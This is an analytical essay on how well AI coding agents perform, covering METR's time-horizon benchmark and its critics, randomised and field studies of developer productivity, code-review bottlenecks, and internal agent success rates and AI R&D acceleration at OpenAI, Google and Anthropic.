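As the two slopes get closer, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point rises sharply. Suppose people have a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.5, and an agent has a four-hour horizon. If the agent's slope is 1, the curves cross at eight hours. If its slope is 0.6, they cross at 128 hours. With the flatter slope, the agent passes only 86% of half-hour tasks instead of 95%, but its success rate falls more slowly, so it looks much better on very long tasks. A few mistakes on easy tasks can flatten a curve this way, as METR's experiment with Opus 4.6's failures showed. Part of an agent's apparent lead on week-long tasks could therefore come from its mistakes on ten-minute ones, even if no week-long tasks were tested.

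The human data in this comparison are weak too. METR has played down the success rates of the people it timed, saying they had too little incentive to succeed. Someone who abandons a task after six hours may be unable to do it or may just not want to continue. If properly motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 would drop from 444 billion minutes to about 36. A conclusion that depends this much on one assumption about motivation isn't reliable.

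On self-contained tasks of up to a few hours, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, GPT-5 passed more often than the professionals METR hired. Later models have longer time horizons and are almost certainly further ahead of those professionals. It is unclear whether they would beat a motivated expert on tasks that take several days, because the human completion times for tasks that long are nearly all guesses.

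The evidence on speed is less disputed. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents write code faster, need to look up less, and take fewer actions, often producing in one go what a person builds up step by step. The comparison leaves out failed runs, which also take time. METR gives no exact figures because speed depends heavily on the scaffold and on the company that runs the model.

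### The people behind the times

The writer Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the data on how long people took are too poor to support the chart at all. METR recruited the engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin estimates that it had about three successful attempts per task, many by the same people, and says that nobody can infer from these how long the tasks would take software engineers in general.

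This is a fair objection to any claim about the average engineer, but it doesn't show that the chart overstates AI's abilities. Most of METR's people went to highly ranked universities. If they are quicker than the average engineer, the agents' horizons would be longer when measured by the average engineer's times.

Witkin's second complaint is that METR paid by the hour, so people who took longer earned more. But METR also paid bonuses for success and speed. Anyone who completed a task got half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it, and the fastest person also got their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. At $80 an hour, on a task that took five hours on average, someone who worked an hour longer than necessary would earn another $80 but could lose a $400 bonus for finishing first. The speed bonus gave people who might finish first a good reason to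 hurry, but not people who knew they were slow.

A bigger weakness is that many of the human times are estimates. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in version 1.1, compared with six of 14 in version 1.0. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of all tasks in the newer set have an expert's estimate in place of a usable measurement.

METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. A task estimated at 12 hours could easily take three hours or 48. These errors don't cancel out. The tasks listed as longest are there partly because someone guessed too high, so they are probably shorter on average than their listed times, and an agent that passes them gets too much credit. METR's rough correction would cut the leading 50% horizons by about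 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no cut to a 60% cut.

Failed attempts have the opposite effect. Someone who works for ten hours and fails has still provided evidence that the task is long, but METR leaves that person out of its average. This is a selection effect, because the times come only from people who finished. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), included the failures, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

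ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while an error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is twice too long, every horizon is also twice too long, but the slope of the line does not change. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about their own results and trust the trend more than any single model's figure.

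The trend could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, and recent progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

### Clean tasks and people new to the project

Every task in the original suite needed a result that a program could mark, which ruled out much ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues note that, unlike much ordinary work, the tasks also don't involve working with or against anyone else and seldom require careful use of a scarce resource. A single mistake seldom ruins the result, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. The researchers scored the longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length.

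Witkin thinks the results for the messiest half should have been the main result, since no model passed more than 30% of those tasks. That figure covers models up to early 2025 and is now out of date. By version 1.1, METR found relatively few tasks of any kind that the latest models couldn't do. The original paper found that success grew at a similar rate on the messy half and the clean half, with no sign of a plateau on the messy tasks.

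METR partly answers the objection about messiness, but even the messiest task in its set has a fixed goal and automatic scoring. Lee's complaint is about work that has neither. In many workplaces it isn't clear what needs doing, the goals change, and colleagues disagree about whether the job went well. METR doesn't really dispute this, and its reviews of AI-written pull requests showed the same gap between automatically scored tasks and real work. The gap also appears inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam contrasts METR's horizons with much shorter ones on real work at OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate for its agents on research tasks of two to four hours.

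Witkin also worries that models have seen the answers. METR took most of its tasks of a minute or more from HCAST, an earlier collection of its own, and about a third of the HCAST task families that Witkin could identify had public solutions. METR found a lower share in version 1.1, where both the task and the solution are public for 28 of 157 HCAST tasks. Leaving out every public task hardly changes most models' horizons, so memorised answers can't explain the trend. But it shortens Opus 4.6's horizon a lot, which is a reason to be careful with that figure.

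The people METR timed were also new to the code, and this may matter more than anything else on the list. Kwa and colleagues gave a small set of METR's own pull requests to contractors and compared their times with the maintainers' times. The contractors took five to 18 times as long. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict but were lower than the maintainers' times would predict. If that ratio held for the whole suite, which is very uncertain, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours of a maintainer's time.

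METR argues that a newcomer is the fair comparison because the agent also starts without prior context. That is right for some purposes, such as choosing between an agent and a freelancer, where a company can use the time horizon more or less as it stands. If the alternative is the engineer who wrote the system, the company should use a much shorter one.

### The 50% threshold

When METR added Mythos Preview to the chart, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability, which he regards as the main problem with generative AI. He also complained that the chart covers only software and that an engineer's real job may involve overseeing projects for months or years. He disputed the claim that Mythos had "broken" the graph, saying the same tasks still left plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95%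 success.

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. Naam reads Mythos Preview's as about four hours, compared with a 50% horizon around the 16-hour limit. The 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same pace as the 50% ones, with doubling times of 204 and 207 days in the original paper. The choice of threshold therefore shifts estimates of agents' progress by a year or more at that pace, but so far it has barely affected the measured growth rate. The 50% figure has a practical advantage because it lies in the part of the curve where passes and failures are both common. The 80% figure depends more on odd failures at easy tasks and on tasks whose human completion times were underestimated, and METR thinks noise in the human times makes it about 20% too low.

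Marcus is right that there are no time-horizon figures for 95% or 99% reliability. METR says measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks could also ruin the result, because at 99% a model can fail only one run in a hundred, and a broken task could cause that failure. METR expects the trend at high reliability to look like the others, but this is a guess based on the 50% and 80% trends.

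## Programmers working with AI: trials and field studies

METR's time horizons describe agents that work alone. Most programmers use an agent to help with their own work, and time horizons don't measure how much more they get done with that help, which researchers call uplift. An engineer who hands a bug to an agent has to describe the problem, wait, read the result and often correct it. If the engineer could have fixed the bug in ten minutes, this may take longer, even when the agent would easily outperform a newcomer to the project. But an agent that fixes only 40% of bugs can save a lot of time if a quick test shows which bugs it fixed.

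A before-and-after count of output can't separate AI's effect from other changes. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, counted the pull requests merged each month in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. The average rose from 38 in 2023 to 797 between January 2025 and June 2026. But the number of contributors also grew by about ten every month, and the study has no comparison group, so it's unclear how much of the 21-fold rise came from AI.

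A randomised trial deals with this by assigning AI to tasks or people at random, so that other differences even out on average. Without a trial, researchers need a comparison group that shows what would have happened anyway.

### METR's first trial

METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025. According to eWeek's *Surprise*, sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they regularly contributed to. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains the procedure. Each developer picked tasks from their own to-do list, broke large ones into pieces of an hour or two, and forecast how long each piece would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". The developers recorded their screens and reported their times. When AI was allowed, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

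Tasks vary a lot in length, so METR used the forecasts to adjust for that. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, infers that the calculation has roughly this form:

log(actual time) = a + b · log(forecast time without AI) + c · (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not)

The effect of AI on task time is then eᶜ − 1. If c is 0.174, for example, tasks take 19% longer with AI.

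METR found that developers took 19% longer when using AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study can't explain this gap. The gap is a good reason to be wary of self-reported gains, including those reported by staff at AI companies.

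The 19% slowdown is now mostly of historical interest because models have improved a great deal. METR's researchers said at the time that future models might well speed up the same developers. The trial was also a hard test for AI, because the developers knew their projects well and worked much faster than newcomers would have. Task selection was a problem too. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, admitted to holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

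### The 2026 follow-up

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 and published the results in February (METR, 2026). The 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. A minus sign in the table means tasks took less time with AI. The last column converts the change in time into tasks finished per hour.

| Developers | Change in task time | Confidence interval | Tasks per hour |
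|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 16% fewer |
| Ten who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% | 22% more |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% | 4% more |

The signs are easy to misread because METR's text calls the result "a speedup of −18%", which literally means a slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to a different mistake, in posts that presented the study as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Both new intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect, and METR considers them too compromised to give a reliable figure.

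By late 2025, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part in METR's study. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

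To see how much this can hide, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI saves only six minutes on each of seven tasks, but it cuts the other three, which the developer would hate to do by hand, to half an hour each.

| Tasks submitted to the trial | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | 14.8 | −26% |
| Eight, with two AI-friendly tasks held back | 16 | 13.8 | −14% |
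| Seven, with all three held back | 14 | 13.3 | −5% |

The trial's estimate is a saving of 5% when the true figure is 26%, even though every submitted task is measured correctly. Randomisation doesn't correct this, because the developer drops the tasks before METR assigns them. The estimate would also be too low if the developers who gain most from AI refused to take part.

METR also found problems it considers less severe. Some developers didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. Some produced better documentation or more tests in one condition than in the other.

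TFD tried to estimate how much the selection matters. The data METR released show a time saving of about 6% overall, with 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and would have resembled the most favourable ones in the data, which gave a saving of about 20%. This method deliberately favours a large speed-up. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a bigger difference, and calculated no margin of error. Still, 20% is a reasonable indication of how large the saving could be without the selection, and METR thinks its own figures are probably a lower bound.

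METR is now considering other designs, such as giving everyone the same fixed tasks or running shorter experiments at higher pay so that fewer people opt out. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI throughout, but that would put off even more of the keenest AI users. It does not seem to have published another trial since.

The largest randomised evidence comes from three older field experiments with 4,867 developers, now published in *Management Science* and summarised in Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026). Developers who received an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks, and the less experienced ones gained more. But that assistant only suggested code completions and couldn't take over a whole task as agents now do, so the 26% figure can't be assumed to hold for agents.

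### Microsoft's rollout

The best evidence on the agents of 2026 comes from companies that logged who used them and when. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026. The tools were Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which programmers run from a command line.

To estimate the effect on output, they took engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January and had regularly merged pull requests before then. For comparison, they sampled engineers who never used either tool, split them into ten groups and calculated each group's daily average. They used the previous 15 months of data to model how the adopters' output moved with that of the ten groups, then predicted what the adopters would have merged from January onwards without the new tools. Anything that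 affects everyone, such as a holiday or a company-wide deadline, also affects the comparison groups, so the prediction accounts for it.

The adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The increase was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a difference within the margin of error. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the calculation as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025, before the real one. They found a change of −1.1%, close to the zero expected from a sound method.

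They also compared each engineer's own weeks. Engineers merged 15.0% more in weeks with three days of agent use than in weeks with none, and 50.1% more in weeks with five or more days. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because an engineer who spends a week in meetings neither opens the agent nor merges much code.

Engineers at Microsoft already had an AI assistant in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding command-line agents to older AI help. The gain over no AI at all could be larger. But the engineers who adopted the agents in the first week chose to do so, and the placebo check can't rule out that something else changed for them in January, such as a product they were about to ship.

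The 24% rise in merged pull requests may overstate or understate the rise in value, because a one-line correction counts the same as a new feature and a change split in three counts as three. Engineers surveyed at the company described using agents for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as splitting a huge test project into five files. Those jobs may be worth doing, but people usually skip the work that matters least. Suppose an engineer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 12.4, and the extra 2.4 are worth half as much as the rest. The value has then risen by 12%, before subtracting the cost of the agent and of the colleagues who review the additional code. If the new pull requests were larger or more ambitious, the value could instead have risen by more than 24%. Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not measure value and leave the question open.

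The researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub. Their affiliation matters most for the comparison of the two tools, where the lift was 24.9% in weeks with Copilot CLI and 11.4% in weeks with Claude Code. They suggest the gap may exist because engineers use the tools for different work, or because Copilot CLI fits Microsoft's own systems better.

### A company that ordered a doubling

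In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, first published in July 2026, He, Agarwal and colleagues tracked 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests. Conditions were unusually favorable, with no limit on spending on AI tools and many new projects, so He and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for the industry.

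The company reached its target in the tenth month. The table gives early and late values for several measures. The early values date from before the order or close to it, except for spending, which starts in July 2025.

| Measure | Early | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Claude Code spending per developer per month | $42 | $856 |
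| Active days per developer per month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Some of the doubling did not come from developers' own use of AI, and may have happened without it. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same. If one developer goes from 20 pull requests to 30 (a factor of 1.5) while those colleagues go from 20 to 24 (a factor of 1.2), the estimated effect is a factor of 1.5 / 1.2, or 1.25.

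On this basis, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching 1.46 times the earlier level by April 2026. The date of the order itself made little difference. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools. Estimates of a single average effect for the whole period range from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

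A public target gives people a reason to inflate the number, so He and colleagues looked for signs of this. The median pull request got larger, which suggests that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests in general, which suggests that developers weren't adding trivial changes. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the gain. The extra code therefore seems to be real work, though none of these checks measures its value.

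Review was the main constraint. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The company coped largely by handing reviews to AI. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, as before, and approved roughly twice as many without comment. Pull requests labelled as AI-written still took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others by the same author. Late in the period, the company began letting some through on automatic approval.

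The gain also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that was not statistically significant. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on mature projects. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) had proposed that gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature code, and that this explains most of the conflict between studies. The company's figures support the claim about new code, though its newer code also uses more modern technology. Studies also conflict because they measure productivity differently. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 different measures in the literature, with a typical study using about five.

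### More code and little more software

The mandate study had no data on finished features, but two larger studies followed the code further. The Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton compared more than 700 companies before and after each adopted agents, using records up to March 2026. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the amount of completed software did not rise by a statistically significant amount. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 days to 10.48. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests reviewers sent back for corrections nearly doubled.

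AI reviewers took part in 10.8% of the pull requests at these companies, compared with 84% at the company that ordered a doubling. That may partly explain why that company pushed so much more code through. It doesn't show that the others should copy it, because nobody yet knows how many faults the AI reviewers miss.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Because so many programmers used AI privately by 2026 that those who seemed not to use it were a poor comparison, the researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from code completion to agents that work unattended, raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

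Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the human work that remains after the code is written. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, where C is the amount of code and R the amount of human review, output is:

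Y = (½ · C⁻³ + ½ · R⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. With C and R both at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because review has not changed. Doubling both doubles the output. If this is right, an AI system that writes code ten times faster than any person adds little until someone or something can also check the code faster.

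The estimate covers public projects and leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of apps in their first three months had not risen in any marketplace. Either the additional apps are poor, or users need time to find them.

### Defects and incidents

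At the company that ordered a doubling, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly as AI took over the writing. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. These results are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But with fewer people reading the code, faults may take longer to surface, and He and colleagues had no records of incidents or of how hard the code is to maintain. Earlier research they cite is mixed. In one study, code from agents needed more rewriting later, but in a controlled experiment, developers who took over AI-assisted code had no more trouble with it than with other code.

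Much of the evidence that AI code is worse comes from companies with something to sell. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, examined 470 open-source pull requests and found an average of 10.83 issues in those written with AI, 68% more than the 6.45 in those written by people alone. But pull requests written with AI also tend to be longer. At the mandate company they changed about 56% more lines than others, and if the same held in CodeRabbit's sample, they would have only about 8% more issues per line. An issue raised by a review tool is also not necessarily a fault that would reach users.

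Pull requests have also grown larger elsewhere. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports that the median at companies DX tracks rose from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026. DX sells such measurements but has no obvious reason to exaggerate this one.

Vendor surveys also suggest that review has become the slow part. In a survey of 700 people by Harness, which sells software-delivery tools, 81% said developers spent more time on code review since adopting AI, according to Express Computer's *AI has outpaced how engineering organisations measure developer productivity*. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that 85% of 1,528 people surveyed by GitLab thought the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and checking it. Both companies have an interest in selling tools for those stages, and METR's first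 trial showed that developers' beliefs can be unreliable. But these answers match the logs analysed by Chen and Stratton and by He and colleagues.

Data on incidents are the scarcest. Michels and colleagues collected cases of security failures in applications built largely by AI, but they stopped adding cases once the pattern was clear, so their list can't show how often such failures happen. Measuring that would require a company to record which code an AI wrote, who reviewed it, and which outages it later caused. The mandate study had the first two kinds of record.

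## AI agents on real work inside AI companies

AI companies can see what their own staff ask agents to do, and often whether the agents succeeded. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Google published success rates from such records, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. The records cover real work, but nobody timed people on the same tasks, and each company decided what outsiders could see.

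### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI explained its method in September 2026. An AI agent judges whether coding agents succeeded at each request from researchers. OpenAI also estimates how long each task would have taken a person. It leaves out results its classifier is unsure about, and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It counts anyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

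OpenAI's November report extended the series. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Leaving out the uncertain results could distort the success rate considerably. Suppose the classifier labels 30 of 100 tasks successes, 35 failures and the other 35 uncertain. The published rate would be 46% (30 of 65), but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. Vague requests are probably harder both to classify and to carry out, so the lower half of that range seems more likely.

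Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The figures understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn which requests tend to succeed.

OpenAI describes the October results as tasks that agents completed on their own. In the September data, by contrast, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition includes human direction and doesn't specify how often the system succeeds. With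 a 35% success rate on tasks that fit into one working day, agents left alone would presumably fail at most tasks that take several days.

### Good at monitoring, poor at serving code

The success rate depends at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. The table combines OpenAI's breakdown with some rates reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article. The broad categories probably include some of the specific tasks.

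| Work | Level | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Specific task | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | Specific task | 72% |
| Communication | Broad category | 69% |
| Analysis | Broad category | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | Broad category | 43% |
| Launching training runs | Specific task | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | Specific task | 29% |
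| Writing code that runs finished models for users | Specific task | 25% |

A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and monitoring one mostly means reading measurements and noticing when something looks wrong. The 25% at the bottom is far below the 97% that Claude Opus 5 scores on SWE-bench Verified, although both tasks are programming. Some of the difference is probably because code that runs finished models has to work quickly on many chips and fit a system that nobody outside the company has seen.

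The 72% for technical questions is consistent with how OpenAI's staff now seek help. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions.

OpenAI also polled 28 of its researchers, and 27 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer together with a 2024 model, Infobae reports. The poll was small, covered only employees of the company that makes the model, and measured preference rather than output. It also doesn't account for price. At the rates OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's agent use in October would have cost about $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over 250 working days. For the heaviest tenth of users, it would have been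 at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

People still supplied nearly all the main ideas. OpenAI asked the researchers behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, where the central ideas had come from. Staff who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said an idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later-stage training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last.

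### Sixteen minutes against nine hours

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that data like these show how badly benchmarks mislead. Naam compares 80% time horizons and puts the one for OpenAI's internal work at about 16 minutes. Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon, and Naam puts the horizon there at about nine minutes.

To measure benchmark performance, Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI built by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Among the models METR has measured, each increase of about five points on the index came with a doubling of the 80% horizon. That rule implies a horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times longer than Google's figure.

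Those two figures are extrapolations, but the gap doesn't depend on them. Naam reads four hours off METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview, which is still 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 27 times Google's nine, and some of the agents in use by the autumn were newer and stronger. OpenAI's and Google's figures are rough too. Naam raised OpenAI's to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools, but describes no such adjustment for Google's.

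### How much of the gap is real?

Much of the gap probably comes from a difference in whose time is used. METR times newcomers, who took five to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small comparison. If OpenAI's time estimates describe someone who knows the company's code, a nine-hour task on METR's scale would take 30 to 105 minutes on OpenAI's, leaving a twofold to sevenfold gap. But OpenAI's September description refers only to the time "a human" would take. If the estimates describe a newcomer, this explanation doesn't work and the full gap Naam described remains.

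The remaining gap is sensitive to the choice of 80% as the success threshold. Suppose 15% of requests fail however short they are, because the instructions were unclear or a server was down. To reach 80% overall, an agent must then succeed at 94% of the other requests (0.80 / 0.85), which limits it to very short tasks. To reach 50%, it needs to succeed at only 59% of them. If 20% of requests were bound to fail, the agent could never exceed 80%, however good it was. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and Naam finds that the uncertainty doesn't change the overall conclusions much.

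OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. The two groups of tasks are one doubling apart, with midpoints of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, so the difference in log-odds between their success rates gives β, the slope in METR's formula. For October this is:

β = ln(0.46/0.54) − ln(0.35/0.65) ≈ 0.46

The rest of METR's formula then gives the horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
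| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope β | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two data points are weak evidence, and the 80% figures extend the curve far below the shortest task in the data. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because that figure is adjusted. But the table does suggest why people can read the same report so differently. Agents at OpenAI got much better at long tasks while still failing a fair number of short ones. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is well within the range METR has found on its benchmark tasks. The 80% horizon barely moved after March on this calculation, and Naam finds that it grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

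The gap to the benchmark is also smaller at a 50% success rate. METR put Mythos Preview near the 16-hour limit of its old tasks, about seven times the 2.2 hours in the table. A newcomer's slowness could explain this whole gap, though the gap would be wider for stronger models.

Errors in the time estimates probably also make OpenAI's 80% horizon too short, as METR thinks they do for its own.

Naam is right that a nine-hour horizon does not equal nine hours of an OpenAI engineer's work. METR says much the same about its own chart, as Naam acknowledges. The argument that progress on real work is far slower than the benchmarks imply is weaker, because it relies on the part of the curve that bad requests and wrong time estimates distort most.

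### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has published less about its agents' success on internal work than OpenAI has, but it privately gave METR much more data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, uses that data to examine how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

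thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could see. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on agents, and code output, and METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. For a few questions, Anthropic judged the information too sensitive even for METR.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

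That interval doesn't include uncertainty about how to do the analysis. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's choices, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Naam holds a version of the first view, attributing much of the publicly visible acceleration to Anthropic catching up with the leaders.

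OpenAI's figures show much less acceleration. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version of the index since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The first rate is about 17% higher, though the periods overlap and the two versions of the index may not match exactly.

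The index also leans towards tasks with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on other work may not have sped up in the same way. METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, gives the same reason why METR's estimate could be too high. But METR also saw signs that AECI sometimes understates practical gains. One possible case is Model 2, an unreleased Anthropic system. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview. On AECI, Model 2 led by only 1.5 points, or about a month of progress.

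### AI's share of the speed-up

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Most of the help comes from AI assisting people. Fully autonomous work has not yet contributed much to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR about early signs that it could.

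Naam summarises a different explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration and leave open how much AI contributed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. The economists could still be right, because companies can also spend more on staff, data and computing for experiments. OpenAI similarly notes that, in its own records, researchers ran more experiments as they used agents more, but the company's computing supply had also grown a lot.

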